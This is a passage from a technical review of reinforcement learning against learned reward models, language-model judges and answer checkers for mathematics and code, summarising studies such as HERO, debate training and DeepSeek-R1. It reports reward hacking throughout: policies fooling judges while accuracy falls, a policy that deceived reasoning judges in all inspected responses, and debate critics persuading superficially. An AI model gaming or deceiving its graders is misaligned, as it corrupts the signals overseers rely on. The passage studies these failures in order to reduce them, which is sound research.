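R = σ(r(response) − r(baseline)) if it passes every judge, and R = 0 if it does not.

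Subtracting the baseline's score makes rewards for different prompts comparable, which raw reward-model scores are not. The algorithm also reduces R as a response differs more from what the starting model would write, reaching zero at a set limit. It then subtracts the batch average, so responses with above-average rewards become more likely and the rest become less likely.

Suppose the two solutions to the fraction problem make up the whole batch, the baseline scores 4.0, and neither solution has drifted. Without a judge, the wrong solution gets a reward of σ(0.75) ≈ 0.68 and the correct one gets σ(0.59) ≈ 0.64. Subtracting the average gives them weights of +0.02 and −0.02, so the algorithm pushes the policy towards the wrong solution and away from the correct one. With the judge, the wrong solution gets 0 and the correct one gets 0.64, so the weights become −0.32 and +0.32. The learned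 score still ranks responses that pass, but it can no longer rank a wrong answer above a right one.

Xu and colleagues tried two other updates. One discards responses that fail the checks and trains the policy to imitate the highest-scoring response that remains. It did best on chat tests and slightly worse on mathematics. The other applies DPO to the highest-scoring response that passed and the lowest-scoring one that failed. It improved results the least, and on MATH it only matched PPO.

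Each task also has its own settings. The researchers sampled more responses and let the policy drift further for mathematics, coding and instruction following, which have precise judges, than for general chat, where no judge can establish which response is best. The algorithm calculates a separate update for each task, then adds the updates using preset weights.

The judges mark correct answers in the wrong format as violations, along with working programs that the script can't extract. Xu and colleagues accept these errors because such errors may teach the policy to follow instructions. The errors may also explain much of the 76% on HumanEval, since the method's advantage over the warm-up model is 61 points without examples and one point with examples.

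### Training without the judges

The PPO baseline differs from Meta's method in several ways besides the judges, including its merged reward model and uniform settings. To isolate the effect of the judges, Xu and colleagues removed them all and changed nothing else. After about 180 of the 600 steps, scores on the coding tests without examples fell much as they had under PPO. The separate helpfulness model, baseline comparison and per-task settings were therefore not enough to prevent the collapse.

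Without judges, the policy still improved somewhat on MATH, GSM8K and the coding tests with examples, but less than with judges. As in the PPO results, the learned reward carried some information about correctness, and checking added more.

However, runs with judges did not always succeed. When the researchers started from the DPO baseline, which had trained for much longer than the warm-up model, the policy's scores started higher but later fell on MATH and on the coding tests with examples. The researchers suggest that so much DPO had limited the policy's ability to explore new responses.

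### Preference data from a general reward model

A more recent study seems to support using a chat reward model for mathematics. In *Data Diversification Methods In Alignment Enhance Math Performance In LLMs*, Dokmeci, Wu and colleagues (2025) used Nvidia's Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward to help build preference pairs for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. In the best results, accuracy rose from 76.1% to 83.2% on GSM8K and from 48.2% to 52.4% on 500 MATH problems.

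They chose this reward model after measuring how often each candidate scored a wrong GSM8K solution above the reference solution. Their error rates look very low because they are calculated over all 1,319 problems, including those the language model solved. The next table uses their counts to show the rate among wrong solutions alone, for solutions by Llama 3.1 8B Instruct.

| Reward model | Published error rate | Wrong solutions scored above the reference | Correct solutions scored above the reference |
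|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-70B-Reward | 3.3% | 20% | 63% |
| URM-Llama-3.1-8B | 3.4% | 20% | 33% |
| Skywork-Reward 27B, version 0.2 | 5.2% | 32% | 49% |
| Skywork-Reward 27B, original | 12.2% | 67% | 97% |

The original Skywork model nearly always ranked the language model's correct solutions above the reference, but it usually ranked the wrong ones above it too, so writing style probably influenced it heavily. URM matched Nemotron on wrong solutions, partly because it tended to rank the reference higher whether or not the other solution was correct. Nemotron was the best of the four at distinguishing correct solutions from wrong ones, but it still ranked one in five wrong solutions above the reference.

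Those errors could not reverse a training label, because the reward model did not decide which solutions were correct. Dokmeci and colleagues generated five solutions per problem, had a language model compare each with the known answer, and kept problems with two or three correct solutions. The reward model then picked the highest-scoring correct solution as "chosen" and the highest-scoring wrong one as "rejected". This makes good use of the reward model's weakness, since the wrong solution it scores highest is a convincing error to train the policy against. The study did not compare this method with picking one correct and one wrong solution at random, so the reward model's contribution is unknown.

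Much of the gain came from how the solutions were generated. In the best method, the language model proposed five approaches to a problem and then wrote a solution using each. Ordinary sampling reached 80.7% on GSM8K. These figures are somewhat inflated because the researchers chose the best settings and stopping points by their scores on the test problems. As in Meta's study, worked examples shrink the difference. With five examples in the prompt, the untrained model scored 83.9% on GSM8K and the model trained with the best method from the first comparison scored 85.0%, so training may have mainly taught the model to solve problems without examples as it already did with them.

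### What separates gains from losses

A short calculation shows how the strength of the policy, the size of the update and the errors in the reward interact. If training maximises the expected reward minus β times the drift from the starting policy, the best possible policy gives each response a probability

π(y) ∝ π₀(y) · e^(r(y)/β),

where π₀ is the starting policy. A smaller β allows a larger update. Suppose correct responses score 1, plain wrong ones 0 and polished wrong ones 1.5. A weaker policy starts with 50% correct, 45% plain wrong and 5% polished wrong responses. A stronger one starts with 90%, 5% and 5%. The table shows the share of correct responses after training.

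| Size of update (1/β) | Weaker policy | Stronger policy | Weaker policy, wrong responses score 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 90% | 50% |
| 1 | 67% | 90% | 73% |
| 2 | 72% | 86% | 88% |
| 4 | 57% | 71% | 98% |
| 6 | 33% | 47% | over 99% |

With the learned score, the weaker policy improves and then deteriorates, as Tülu did on GSM8K. The reward model initially ranks 90% of the weaker policy's correct-incorrect pairs correctly, but large updates make the few responses it overrates more common. The stronger policy has almost nothing to gain from the learned score, because half of its remaining errors are persuasive and the same reward model ranks only 50% of its pairs correctly. A checker removes the limit on how large an update can be and still help, which is why Meta could let the policy drift further on tasks with precise judges.

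The evidence on policy strength is less clear than the calculation suggests. PPO raised Tülu's GSM8K score by 12 points with the larger reward model and raised the score of Meta's policy by only three, but each run removed between a fifth and a quarter of the policy's errors. In the counts from Dokmeci and colleagues, URM scored 13% of Mistral 7B's wrong solutions above the reference and 52% of those from Gemma 2 9B, a much stronger model. But URM also favoured Gemma's correct solutions, so style may explain much of the difference. Nemotron showed no such trend.

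The prompts also matter. Ivison and colleagues trained a policy based on Llama 3 8B with their 70B reward model. On UltraFeedback prompts, its reasoning score rose from 58.6% to 60.8% and its coding score fell from 56.4% to 55.0%. When they mixed in more mathematics and code prompts, reasoning fell to 40.6% and coding to 48.2%, although the same mixture had not harmed Tülu. They offer no specific explanation. The reward model was built on the older Llama 2 family, so the newer policy's responses to unfamiliar prompts may have been too unlike the reward model's training data.

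Large updates can also lower accuracy when the labels are right. Dokmeci and colleagues tried ORPO, a relative of DPO, at its originally recommended learning rate, and GSM8K accuracy fell from 76.1% to 45.6%. At about a tenth of that rate, accuracy rose to 76.9%. In another run, MATH accuracy fell from 50.6% after one pass through the data to 9.8% after three. All the preference pairs had been checked against known answers, so a wrong reward is not the only possible cause of a policy's collapse.

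Newer reward models have not removed the danger of long training, as the collapse of the coding policy trained on Skywork-Reward-V2 shows.

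## Training on school mathematics against a judge without the answer key

Learned rewards have looked safest in school mathematics, because PPO against reward models trained on preferences raised GSM8K scores for both Tülu and Meta's policy. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, found no such gain when small policies trained on GSM8K against language models that judged solutions without the answer key. The judges accepted more and more answers, while the share of correct answers stayed flat or fell.

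### Turning "Yes" and "No" into a reward

The policies were Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. After brief supervised training on worked solutions, the smaller one solved 33% of 200 held-out problems and the larger one 61%. The eight judges were chatbots from the Qwen, Llama and OLMo families, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, which Wang used without training them to judge. Each judge was given the problem and the proposed solution and asked whether the final answer was correct, Yes or No.

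A language model gives every possible next token a raw score, called a logit. Wang took the difference between two of them,

G = logit(Yes) − logit(No),

and converted it into a reward between 0 and 1,

R = σ(aG + b),

with a and b fitted for each judge on answers that the policies wrote before this training. G is the logarithm of how many times likelier "Yes" is than "No". With a = 1 and b = 0, a judge that is four times as likely to answer "Yes" has a G of ln 4, or about 1.39, and gives a reward of 0.8.

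At each step, the policy wrote eight solutions to each of eight problems. The training algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), takes each solution's reward, subtracts the average for the eight solutions to that problem, and divides by their standard deviation. Suppose all eight are wrong and their rewards range only from 0.70 to 0.75. GRPO still pushes the policy towards the one the judge scored highest, as strongly as if the same pattern of rewards ranged from 0 to 1. A checker would give all eight the same reward, so there would be no push. Wang used no penalty for drifting from the starting model.

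### More answers accepted, no more of them correct

The table shows the smaller policy's results with seven judges. AUC is the chance that a judge initially scored a random correct answer above a random wrong one, so it is like pairwise accuracy with pairs drawn across problems. Wang set each judge's pass mark so that it accepted 80% of correct answers at the start.

| Judge | AUC at the start | Correct answers | All answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
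|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.885 | 33% → 33% | 47% → 58% | 16% → 47% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.844 | 33% → 25% | 57% → 91% | 27% → 86% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.842 | 33% → 30% | 60% → 88% | 28% → 76% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.829 | 33% → 21% | 59% → 94% | 27% → 89% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.762 | 33% → 11% | 60% → 91% | 45% → 91% |
| OLMo 2 1B | 0.759 | 33% → 2% | 62% → 100% | 43% → 99% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.740 | 33% → 9% | 68% → 100% | 45% → 99% |

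*The last column comes from training problems and averages steps 101 to 150. The two before it compare held-out problems at the start and after 150 steps.*

The larger policy did somewhat better, staying at 61% accuracy with the 7B Qwen judge and falling to 43% with the 1.5B one. Across all 12 combinations of policy and judge, average accuracy never rose more than 3.7 points during training, which is about the sampling error on 200 problems.

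To test whether the judges had kept the policies from improving, Wang repeated the training with a reward based on the true answers. The larger policy gained 5.4 points on 500 problems, so the judges were the reason it had not improved before. The smaller one gained 2.2 points, which is within the margin of error, so it might not have improved with any reward. But it solved 32% of the held-out problems after training on true answers, whereas training against three of the judges lowered its score to 11% or less.

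Accuracy on the training samples overstated the policy's improvement. It rose in 11 of the 12 combinations, in one case from 23% to 47%. The policy picks each token partly at random during training, but always picks the most likely token on the held-out test. Wang compared the two methods after 50 steps for the larger policy and the 3B Qwen judge. Accuracy had risen by 23 points with random sampling, but by only 3.5 points with the most likely tokens, which could be noise. The policy had mostly learned to give its usual answer more consistently.

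Most of the wrong answers the judges accepted were ordinary mistakes. In one problem, Randy draws 5 pictures, Peter draws 3 more than Randy, and Quincy draws 20 more than Peter. The larger policy correctly worked out 5, 8 and 28, then gave their sum as 31 instead of 41. The 7B Qwen judge gave this solution a reward of 0.82. In a sample of 220 accepted answers that the answer-matching script had marked wrong, 127 used a wrong method and 54 contained an arithmetic slip. The wrong answers the judges accepted were no longer than the ones they rejected, and usually shorter, so length does not explain the judges' mistakes.

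### Judge strength or a lead over the policy

Wang asked whether a judge's resistance depends on its own ability or on how far it is ahead of the policy. Wang measured the rise in the share of wrong answers the judge accepted, divided by the largest possible rise. For the 7B Qwen judge and the smaller policy, this is about (0.47 − 0.16) / (1 − 0.16), or 0.37.

Judges with a higher AUC were fooled less, with a rank correlation of −0.69 over the 12 combinations. The correlation with the judge's lead over the policy was −0.30, too weak to distinguish from zero. Larger judges did better than smaller ones from the same family, but size did not predict performance well across families. With the smaller policy, the measure was 0.37 for the 7B Qwen judge, 0.67 for the 8B Llama judge and 0.85 for the 7B OLMo judge.

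Wang also chose some comparisons in advance. By a measure that combines AUC with the policy's accuracy, the 3B Qwen judge led the smaller policy by more than the 7B judge led the larger one. If a lead over the policy protected a judge, the 3B judge should have lasted at least as long as the 7B judge. But it reached the halfway mark on the scale after about 26 steps, while the 7B judge took about 90.

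This favours judge strength as the explanation, but 12 combinations are too few to rule out the other explanation. Only one judge was smaller than its policy, and it solved the problems about as well as the policy did. The study therefore provides little evidence about judges much weaker than the models they grade.

Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, had found the same divergence when a model trained on its own verdicts. On GSM8K, the share of answers it accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while accuracy stayed near 20%. Zhou also worked out how large the gap can get. If a policy is right with probability A, and the judge accepts correct answers with probability t and wrong ones with probability f, then

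acceptance − A = (1 − A)f − A(1 − t) ≤ 1 − A.

At 20% accuracy, the judge can overstate the policy's success by up to 80 points, and the measured gap was 74. Zhou had kept accuracy low by making the policy answer without its usual reasoning. When the policy could reason, its accuracy started at 84% and the gap was only about 9 points. The judge therefore can't overstate success by much when the policy solves nearly every GSM8K problem, but it still can on problems the policy mostly fails.

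### What carries over to chat reward models

Wang's judges were prompted language models, not chat reward models, but the two produce scores in nearly the same way. Both process a solution once and output a number without writing out any working. In a prompted model, each logit is a weighted sum of the numbers in the model's internal state at the last token, so G is also a weighted sum of those numbers. The linear layer that developers add to build a reward model computes a weighted sum of that state too.

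Training against a chat reward model should therefore also make the wrong solutions it overrates more common. High accuracy at the start gives limited protection. The best chat reward models of 2025 got about 90% of JudgeBench's mathematics pairs right, which is close to the AUC of the 7B Qwen judge, although the problems differ. That judge ended up accepting about half of the policies' wrong answers.

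The flat accuracy carries over less well, since Tülu and Meta's policy both improved under PPO. Those policies and reward models were much larger, and the Tülu runs penalised drift. The mistakes may also differ. Wang's prompt covered only the final answer, whereas preference training also makes a reward model's scores depend on style, so a policy might exploit style before arithmetic slips.

Zhou found that a judge accepted 1.2% of wrong answers when it had to write down its own answer before assessing the policy's, compared with 71.9% when a prompt merely told it to recompute the answer. In a stricter version, the judge solved the problem without seeing the policy's solution, and the reward depended on whether the two answers matched. This version accepted none of about 380 wrong answers during training. An ordinary chat reward model cannot use either method because it outputs only a scalar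 score and cannot write an answer of its own.

The remedy also needs a judge that can solve the problems, and Zhou's judge solved 93% of them. In a separate test, judges chose among 16 programs per task, and Zhou measured how far their acceptance rate exceeded the share of chosen programs that worked. Answering first reduced this gap from 38 to 23 percentage points for an 8B judge but increased it from 59 to 64 for a 1.7B judge, whose own solutions were mostly wrong.

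### Judges that reason before scoring

An obvious improvement is to let the judge think before it gives a score. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, compared judges that did this with judges that scored directly. They fine-tuned Qwen3 models to predict the marks from 0 to 9 that a larger model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, gave to responses to general chat prompts. The reward was the average of the possible marks, weighted by the probability the judge gave each one. The judges that scored directly are the most similar to chat reward models in these studies, because they learned from chat data and gave a number straight away.

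Every policy trained against a direct judge eventually earned close to the maximum reward from that judge, while its scores from gpt-oss-120b rose at first and then fell. Larger judges delayed the fall but did not prevent it, and a penalty for drift did not prevent it either. The judges' agreement with gpt-oss-120b on a fixed test did little to predict this, since it was 0.88 for the direct 14B judge and 0.89 for the reasoning 8B judge.

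When policies were trained with reasoning judges, their scores from gpt-oss-120b kept rising, but the researchers found that a policy based on Llama 3.1 8B had learned to deceive the judges instead of answering well. It did so in all of the more than 100 responses they inspected. Its responses also fooled GPT-4.1, the judge for the public benchmark Arena-Hard, where the policy scored 89.6% on creative writing, higher than Gemini 2.5. Rewriting the instructions for gpt-oss-120b to target the deception did not solve the problem.

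Reasoning judges that had not first imitated gpt-oss-120b's written reasoning also led to the same rise and fall as the direct judges. Those that had imitated it may therefore have helped policies find responses that gpt-oss-120b in particular rated highly. Liu and colleagues measured preference, not correctness, so their results are not direct evidence about mathematics. They do show that a second language model can miss reward hacking, much as people missed the errors of policies trained to win their approval.

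### Graders that check each step

Process reward models seem better suited to mathematics, because they learn to judge individual steps of a solution. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen policy on 2024 AIME contest problems, using two such models as the reward.

| Process reward model | Reward after training | Accuracy during training |
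|---|---|---|
| Skywork-o1-Open-PRM-1.5B | over 0.8 | at most 3–4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 1.0 | fell to 0% |

The Qwen grader did best of five on the RewardBench pairs after researchers replaced both solutions in each pair. It is good at telling correct solutions from wrong ones, yet within about 100 training steps it was giving full marks to a policy that solved no problems. It was trained to locate the first mistake, not to measure progress towards an answer, so a response can score well without solving the problem.

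In the experiment with the Skywork grader, the researchers reworded the trained policy's solutions without changing the mathematics. The average reward fell from 0.64 to 0.47, compared with 0.25 for the untrained policy. They therefore attribute 43% of the gain, (0.64 − 0.47) / (0.64 − 0.25), to style. The other 57% remained after rewording, but accuracy is so low that correct mathematics can't explain most of it.

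In a separate test on existing solutions (with a larger Skywork model), rewording the solutions hardly changed either grader's scores. Changing the numbers in the question, so that the solution no longer fitted, lowered the Qwen grader's score by 0.85 on average but the Skywork grader's by only 0.45. Although both graders seemed insensitive to style in this test, the policy still found a style that the Skywork grader overrated.

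The experiment shows that the graders' scores can approach the maximum without any improvement in the mathematics, but not that the graders prevented the policy from learning. The policy could solve almost none of the problems to begin with, and 3–4% of an AIME contest is about one problem. Tiwari and colleagues also don't report a run with true answers as the reward, and Wang's smaller policy hardly improved even with that reward.

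### Adding an opponent

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to help the judge by giving it an opposing argument, in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026). Their policy was a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, the judge was the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, and the problems resembled those of the AIME. One copy of the policy wrote a solution, and another wrote a short critique of it. The judge read both and voted eight times on whether the final answer was correct. If six votes favoured the solution, for example, its author received a reward of 0.75 and the critic 0.25. Training improved the policy in both roles, but the judge was not trained.

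| Training reward | Peak accuracy on held-out problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| Answer checker | 77.3% |

The critic recovered 45% of the gap between the judge and the checker. More importantly, accuracy held steady after its peak with the critic but declined with the judge alone. That stability is useful to a developer who has no answer key and can't tell when to stop training. The judge alone also did better here than in Wang's study, since the policy started below 67% and improved before it declined. This judge could reason before voting and solved about two thirds of the problems itself, while Wang's judge answered with a single word.

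When the researchers stopped the judge from reasoning and limited it to short verdicts, it was fooled much faster. Letting the solution's author reply to the critique made up for most of the loss in accuracy. In another variant, closer to how developers collect chat preferences, the judge saw two solutions without a critique and rewarded the one it preferred. The policy learned to fool it even faster than when it judged one solution at a time.

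Debate has its own form of reward hacking, because the critic is also rewarded for persuading the judge. In early runs with no limit on critique length, the critic won almost every time, and Brown-Cohen and Kenton report in a post also titled *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* that accuracy collapsed. The team therefore limited critiques to 50–150 words, which may be too few to explain a subtle error. Even then, the critic used superficial persuasion alongside real objections. Brown-Cohen and Kenton accept a critic that argues against every solution, and even lies, because developers would use only the policy's solutions after training. But they see the superficial persuasion as a sign that the critic is hacking the judge, and they call what its critiques say perhaps the most pressing limitation of the work.

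The judge seems to be the main bottleneck. When Kenton and colleagues trained a critic on true labels, it learned to tell correct solutions from wrong ones reasonably well but was slow to learn to convince the judge of the right verdict. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), which involved no training, points to a similar limit. A critic improved the judge's verdicts by 7 to 16 points in three of five pairings and not at all in the other two. It helped only when it was better than the judge at recognising correct answers and the judge checked its claims instead of repeating them. A chat reward model could read a critique placed after a solution, but it would have to check the critique's claims in a single reading, which ordinary preference data would not have taught it to do.

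## HERO and other ways of combining a learned reward with a checker

A checker is hard to exploit, but it can reject a right answer written in an unfamiliar form. A learned reward is more likely to accept such an answer, but policies learn to exploit that leniency. *Hybrid Reinforcement* (Tao, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) combines the two in a method called HERO, in which a checker sorts a policy's answers into right and wrong, and a reward model ranks the answers within each group.

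### A strict checker and a lenient reward model

The team first measured how each kind of grader errs. They had three language models answer each of the 250 mathematics problems in HardVerify-Math, an existing benchmark. Its makers chose about half of the problems because checkers tend to reject right answers to them. This table shows how several graders judged the 750 answers.

| Grader | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Verdicts correct |
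|---|---|---|---|
| Simple matching rule | 10.1% | 0.3% | 53.6% |
| Math-Verify, standard library | 38.6% | 1.6% | 67.6% |
| Math-Verify, version in the verl training software | 68.4% | 0.0% | 83.7% |
| Small language model trained to compare answers | 49.5% | 6.3% | 70.9% |
| AceMath-7B reward model, score of at least 1 | 91.7% | 46.4% | 73.2% |
| AceMath-7B reward model, score of at least 5 | 73.8% | 23.9% | 74.9% |

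These percentages imply that about 387 of the 750 answers were right. The best checker rejected about 122 of these right answers but accepted no wrong ones. At its loosest cut-off, the reward model rejected only about 32 right answers but accepted about 168 wrong ones. When the cut-off was raised to 5, it accepted about the same share of right answers as the checker, but it still accepted almost a quarter of the wrong ones.

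A single cut-off for all problems also puts the reward model at a disadvantage, because it was trained only to rank answers to the same problem. It did better when Tao and colleagues tested it on such rankings, using groups of answers from a training run. For the median problem, it had a 92% chance of scoring an answer the checker accepted above one the checker rejected, and the mean across problems was 79%. In 13.7% of the groups, though, it was close to guessing. HERO uses only these comparisons within a problem.

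### Ranking answers within each verdict

HERO's reward for an answer depends on the checker's verdict and on where the reward model's score r falls among the answers that got the same verdict:

r̂ = −α + 2α · (r − min) / (max − min + ε) if the checker rejects the answer,

r̂ = (1 − β) + 2β · (r − min) / (max − min + ε) if the checker accepts it.

The terms min and max are the lowest and highest scores in that verdict group, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Rejected answers get rewards from −α to α, and accepted ones from 1 − β to 1 + β. The two ranges can't overlap if α + β is less than 1. Tao and colleagues set both α and β to 0.05 for easily checked training problems and to 0.1 for the rest.

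Suppose a policy writes four answers to one problem, the checker accepts the first two, and both range parameters are 0.1. The last three columns show how strongly GRPO would push the policy towards each answer, calculated as the answer's reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation.

| Answer | Checker | Reward model | HERO reward | Push, checker only | Push, reward model only | Push, HERO |
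|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 0.9 | +1.00 | −0.78 | +0.78 |
| B | 1 | 6 | 1.1 | +1.00 | +0.47 | +1.18 |
| C | 0 | 9 | 0.1 | −1.00 | +1.41 | −0.78 |
| D | 0 | 1 | −0.1 | −1.00 | −1.09 | −1.18 |

The reward model scores C highest, so training on its scores alone would reinforce a wrong answer most strongly. HERO keeps C below both accepted answers and uses the reward model only to rank B above A and C above D.

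HERO's main attraction is that it still ranks the answers when the checker gives them all the same verdict, whereas a checker alone would provide no signal. But in standard GRPO, HERO limits the reward model's influence only when the verdicts differ. If the checker rejected all four answers, their HERO rewards would again run from −0.1 to 0.1, and dividing by the standard deviation would stretch that narrow range back to full size. The pushes would then be the same as with the reward model alone, however small α is.

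HERO also gives each prompt a weight:

w = w_min + (w_max − w_min) / (1 + e^(−k(σ − σ̄))),

where σ is the standard deviation of the reward model's scores for that prompt and σ̄ is its running average. With the main text's settings (0.5, 2 and k = 5), a prompt with an average spread gets a weight of 1.25, and one with a spread 0.3 above average gets 1.73. The idea is to concentrate training on problems where the answers differ most in quality. The paper's formula multiplies the reward by this weight, but such a factor would cancel when GRPO divides by the standard deviation. To have any effect, the weight has to come after that division, as the method's name, "variance-aware advantage reweighting", suggests.

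### What HERO gained

Tao and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base with each reward on 2,000 problems, after brief supervised training on its own correct solutions. They tested it on four benchmarks with easily checked answers and two with answers that are hard to check. On those two, GPT-4o compared each answer with the reference. Each cell gives average accuracy on the easily checked benchmarks, then on the hard-to-check ones.

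| Training problems | Reward model only | Checker only | HERO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to check | 56.4% / 54.6% | 58.3% / 57.1% | 62.0% / 66.3% |
| Hard to check | 55.1% / 53.7% | 47.4% / 54.2% | 56.8% / 56.5% |
| Half of each | 55.1% / 54.0% | 56.1% / 58.9% | 58.8% / 64.1% |

*Before this training, the policy scored 48.2% / 47.1%. The paper prints identical results on all four easily checked tests for two of the reward-model runs, so one of the two 55.1% figures may be a copying error.*

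HERO did best in every row, but its lead on the hard-to-check tests shrank to about two points when the training problems were also hard to check. On such problems, the checker would often reject every answer, so only the reward model would rank them. The selection of these problems may also have affected the result, because the team picked ones for which a generated solution had failed the checker, and a solution can fail because it is wrong or because its format is unusual.

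HERO's largest gain, on HardVerify-Math, did not carry over to a second policy. Qwen scored 73.2% with HERO and 61.0% with the checker alone. OctoThinker-8B, trained on the same easily checked problems, scored 28.4% with HERO and 31.6% with the checker alone. It still scored about two points higher with HERO on average across the hard-to-check tests.

Tao and colleagues also tested changes to parts of the method, using Qwen and the easily checked training problems. Removing the prompt weights lowered accuracy on HardVerify-Math from 73.2% to 69.4%. Using a reward model ten times as large gave 71.4%, so the larger model did not help. Spreading out the rewards of rejected answers, while giving all accepted answers the same reward, raised accuracy from 62.2% to 68.4%. They conclude that ranking wrong answers matters more than ranking right ones.

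Training on the reward model alone showed why the checker is needed. When the training problems were hard to check, the average reward rose from below 5 to above 40 in 150 steps, but accuracy on 500 MATH problems fell from about 75% at step 50 to below 20% at step 100 and almost zero at step 150. When the training problems were easy to check, accuracy levelled off at about 80%. The reward model, AceMath, had learned from labels made by comparing final answers, so the hard-to-check problems were further from what it had learned to judge.

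### Whether a chat reward model could take AceMath's place

All of HERO's results use AceMath reward models, so they don't show whether a chat reward model would work as well. The closest test of this is Meta's constrained training, in which a helpfulness model trained mostly on chat preferences ranked only the responses that passed the judges. Tao and colleagues cite a 2025 system by Peng and colleagues that adds correctness signals to human-preference scores, but don't compare HERO with it.

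Using a chat reward model to rank accepted answers would probably do little harm. If it preferred the tidier of two correct solutions, the policy would learn to write tidy correct solutions. Ranking rejected answers is riskier. AceMath may score a solution with one mistake above one with no sensible approach, which would help a policy that can't yet solve the problem. A chat reward model with a strong style bias would favour the most polished wrong answer, and the checker would not counteract that bias when it rejects every answer.

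Setting α to zero would avoid this, because all rejected answers would then get the same reward, as in Meta's method. But it would also remove the part of HERO that seems to help most.

### Adding the two rewards together

A simpler hybrid adds the checker's verdict to the reward model's score. In the example with answers A to D, equal weights give totals of 1.5, 3.5, 4.5 and 0.5, so the wrong answer C comes first again. Even with 90% of the weight on the verdict, a wrong answer beats a right one if the reward model scores it more than nine points higher.

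Tao and colleagues also combined the checker's and reward model's scores directly, with weights of 10%, 50% and 90% on the checker. Accuracy on HardVerify-Math was between 60.2% and 61.4%, about the same as with the checker alone. The reward model therefore helped only when HERO kept its scores within ranges set by the checker's verdicts.

Chambon, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found a clearer loss in *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization*, where they trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to write programs that are both correct and fast. Their second signal was measured running time rather than a learned score, but combining it with correctness poses the same problem.

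| Reward | Correct | Correct and in the faster half of human solutions |
|---|---|---|
| One pass mark that requires both correctness and speed | 46.2% | 31.3% |
| −1 if wrong; from 0 to 1 by speed if correct | 47.6% | 24.3% |
| Correctness and speed added together | 35.8% | 25.4% |
| Speed only | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Correctness ranged from 35.8% to 42.2% across four versions of the sum, but stayed at about 46% with a single pass mark for correctness and speed. Chambon and colleagues explain that the sum still gave fast but wrong programs part of the reward. The method in the second row of the table prevents this, much as HERO does, and kept correctness high. However, it produced fewer fast programs than the single pass mark, probably because small differences in measured time are partly noise. Small differences between a reward model's scores for two correct solutions could also be partly noise,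 which may be why ranking accepted answers contributed less to HERO.

### A different reward for each kind of task

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek kept the two kinds of reward separate when training its reasoning model. For mathematics, a rule compared the final answer with a reference, and for programming contests, the company ran the code on test cases. A second rule rewarded the correct format. R1-Zero, an early version trained only with such rules, went from 15.6% to 77.9% on the 2024 AIME contest.

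DeepSeek says it did not use learned rewards on reasoning tasks because it had found that policies hack them during large-scale training. It adds that retraining the reward model in response takes a lot of computing power and complicates the process.

DeepSeek trained a chat reward model for general prompts, which have no answer key. The model learned from 66,000 preference pairs, none of them about reasoning tasks. DeepSeek's previous model, V3, judged each pair four times with the responses in random order, and the company kept only pairs with a clear winner. It also kept the preferred and rejected responses about equally long overall, so that the reward model would not learn to favour length. During training, the reward model scored only the final reply, not the reasoning before it.

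Even so, the company used preference rewards in only the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, because longer use could lead to reward hacking. In an experiment with the helpfulness reward model, the reward kept rising while performance on Codeforces contest problems fell. Routing stops a chat reward model from grading code directly, but the same network handles every kind of prompt, so training it to score higher with that model on other prompts can still make its code worse.

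Routing also depends on having enough checkable tasks. R1 ranked above 96.3% of human competitors on Codeforces, up from 58.7% for V3. On the bug-fixing tasks in SWE-bench Verified, R1 scored 49.2%, only slightly above V3's 42.0%. DeepSeek says it had very little reinforcement learning data for software engineering.

### Judges that run calculations

Another approach is to build a judge that can do some of the checker's work without an answer key. In *AgentV-RL*, Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained a four-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 to examine solutions in two passes. In the forward pass, the judge plans a list of steps to check, works through them in order and gives a verdict. In the backward pass, it starts from the conclusion and checks whether the problem's conditions support it. The judge can run up to three short Python programs in each pass. The final score is the average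 probability it assigns to "True" in the two passes.

Training required an answer key. The team first trained the judge to imitate 15,000 examinations that had reached the right verdict, then used reinforcement learning on another 50,000 solutions, with a reward of 1 for a right verdict and −1 for a wrong one.

They compared it with other graders by having each choose from the same 128 solutions per problem, written by Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

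| Grader | MATH, 500 problems | Gaokao 2023 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Llama 3.1 8B (general) | 53.8% | 39.7% | 36.7% |
| INF-ORM, Llama 3.1 70B (general) | 55.4% | 44.4% | 40.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B (process reward model) | 70.2% | 54.3% | 46.7% |
| Qwen3-4B, prompted to judge | 72.4% | 51.9% | 36.7% |
| AgentV-RL, Llama 3.1 8B | 60.6% | 47.0% | 40.0% |
| AgentV-RL, Qwen3-4B | 79.0% | 57.4% | 53.3% |

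The published results imply that a single solution was right about 47% of the time on the MATH problems, so using either of the two chat reward models to choose among 128 samples raised accuracy by only seven or eight percentage points. The comparison does not include majority voting.

AgentV-RL's 25-point lead over Skywork-Reward-V2 comes much more from its starting model than from its tools. Running Python added 1.6 points on MATH, where the judge scored 77.4% without it. The starting model, Qwen3-4B, scored 72.4% with a prompt alone. When Zhang and colleagues built their judge on Llama 3.1 8B, the model underlying Skywork-Reward-V2, the lead shrank to seven points.

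Tools may have added little because the judge often did not use them. It made no Python calls in at least half of the cases it got wrong, and about a tenth of its calls ended in an error. A program also tests only what the judge writes it to test. When Zhang and colleagues applied the judge to code from LiveCodeBench, it gave the right verdict 70.9% of the time, compared with 57.1% for the untrained Qwen3-4B.

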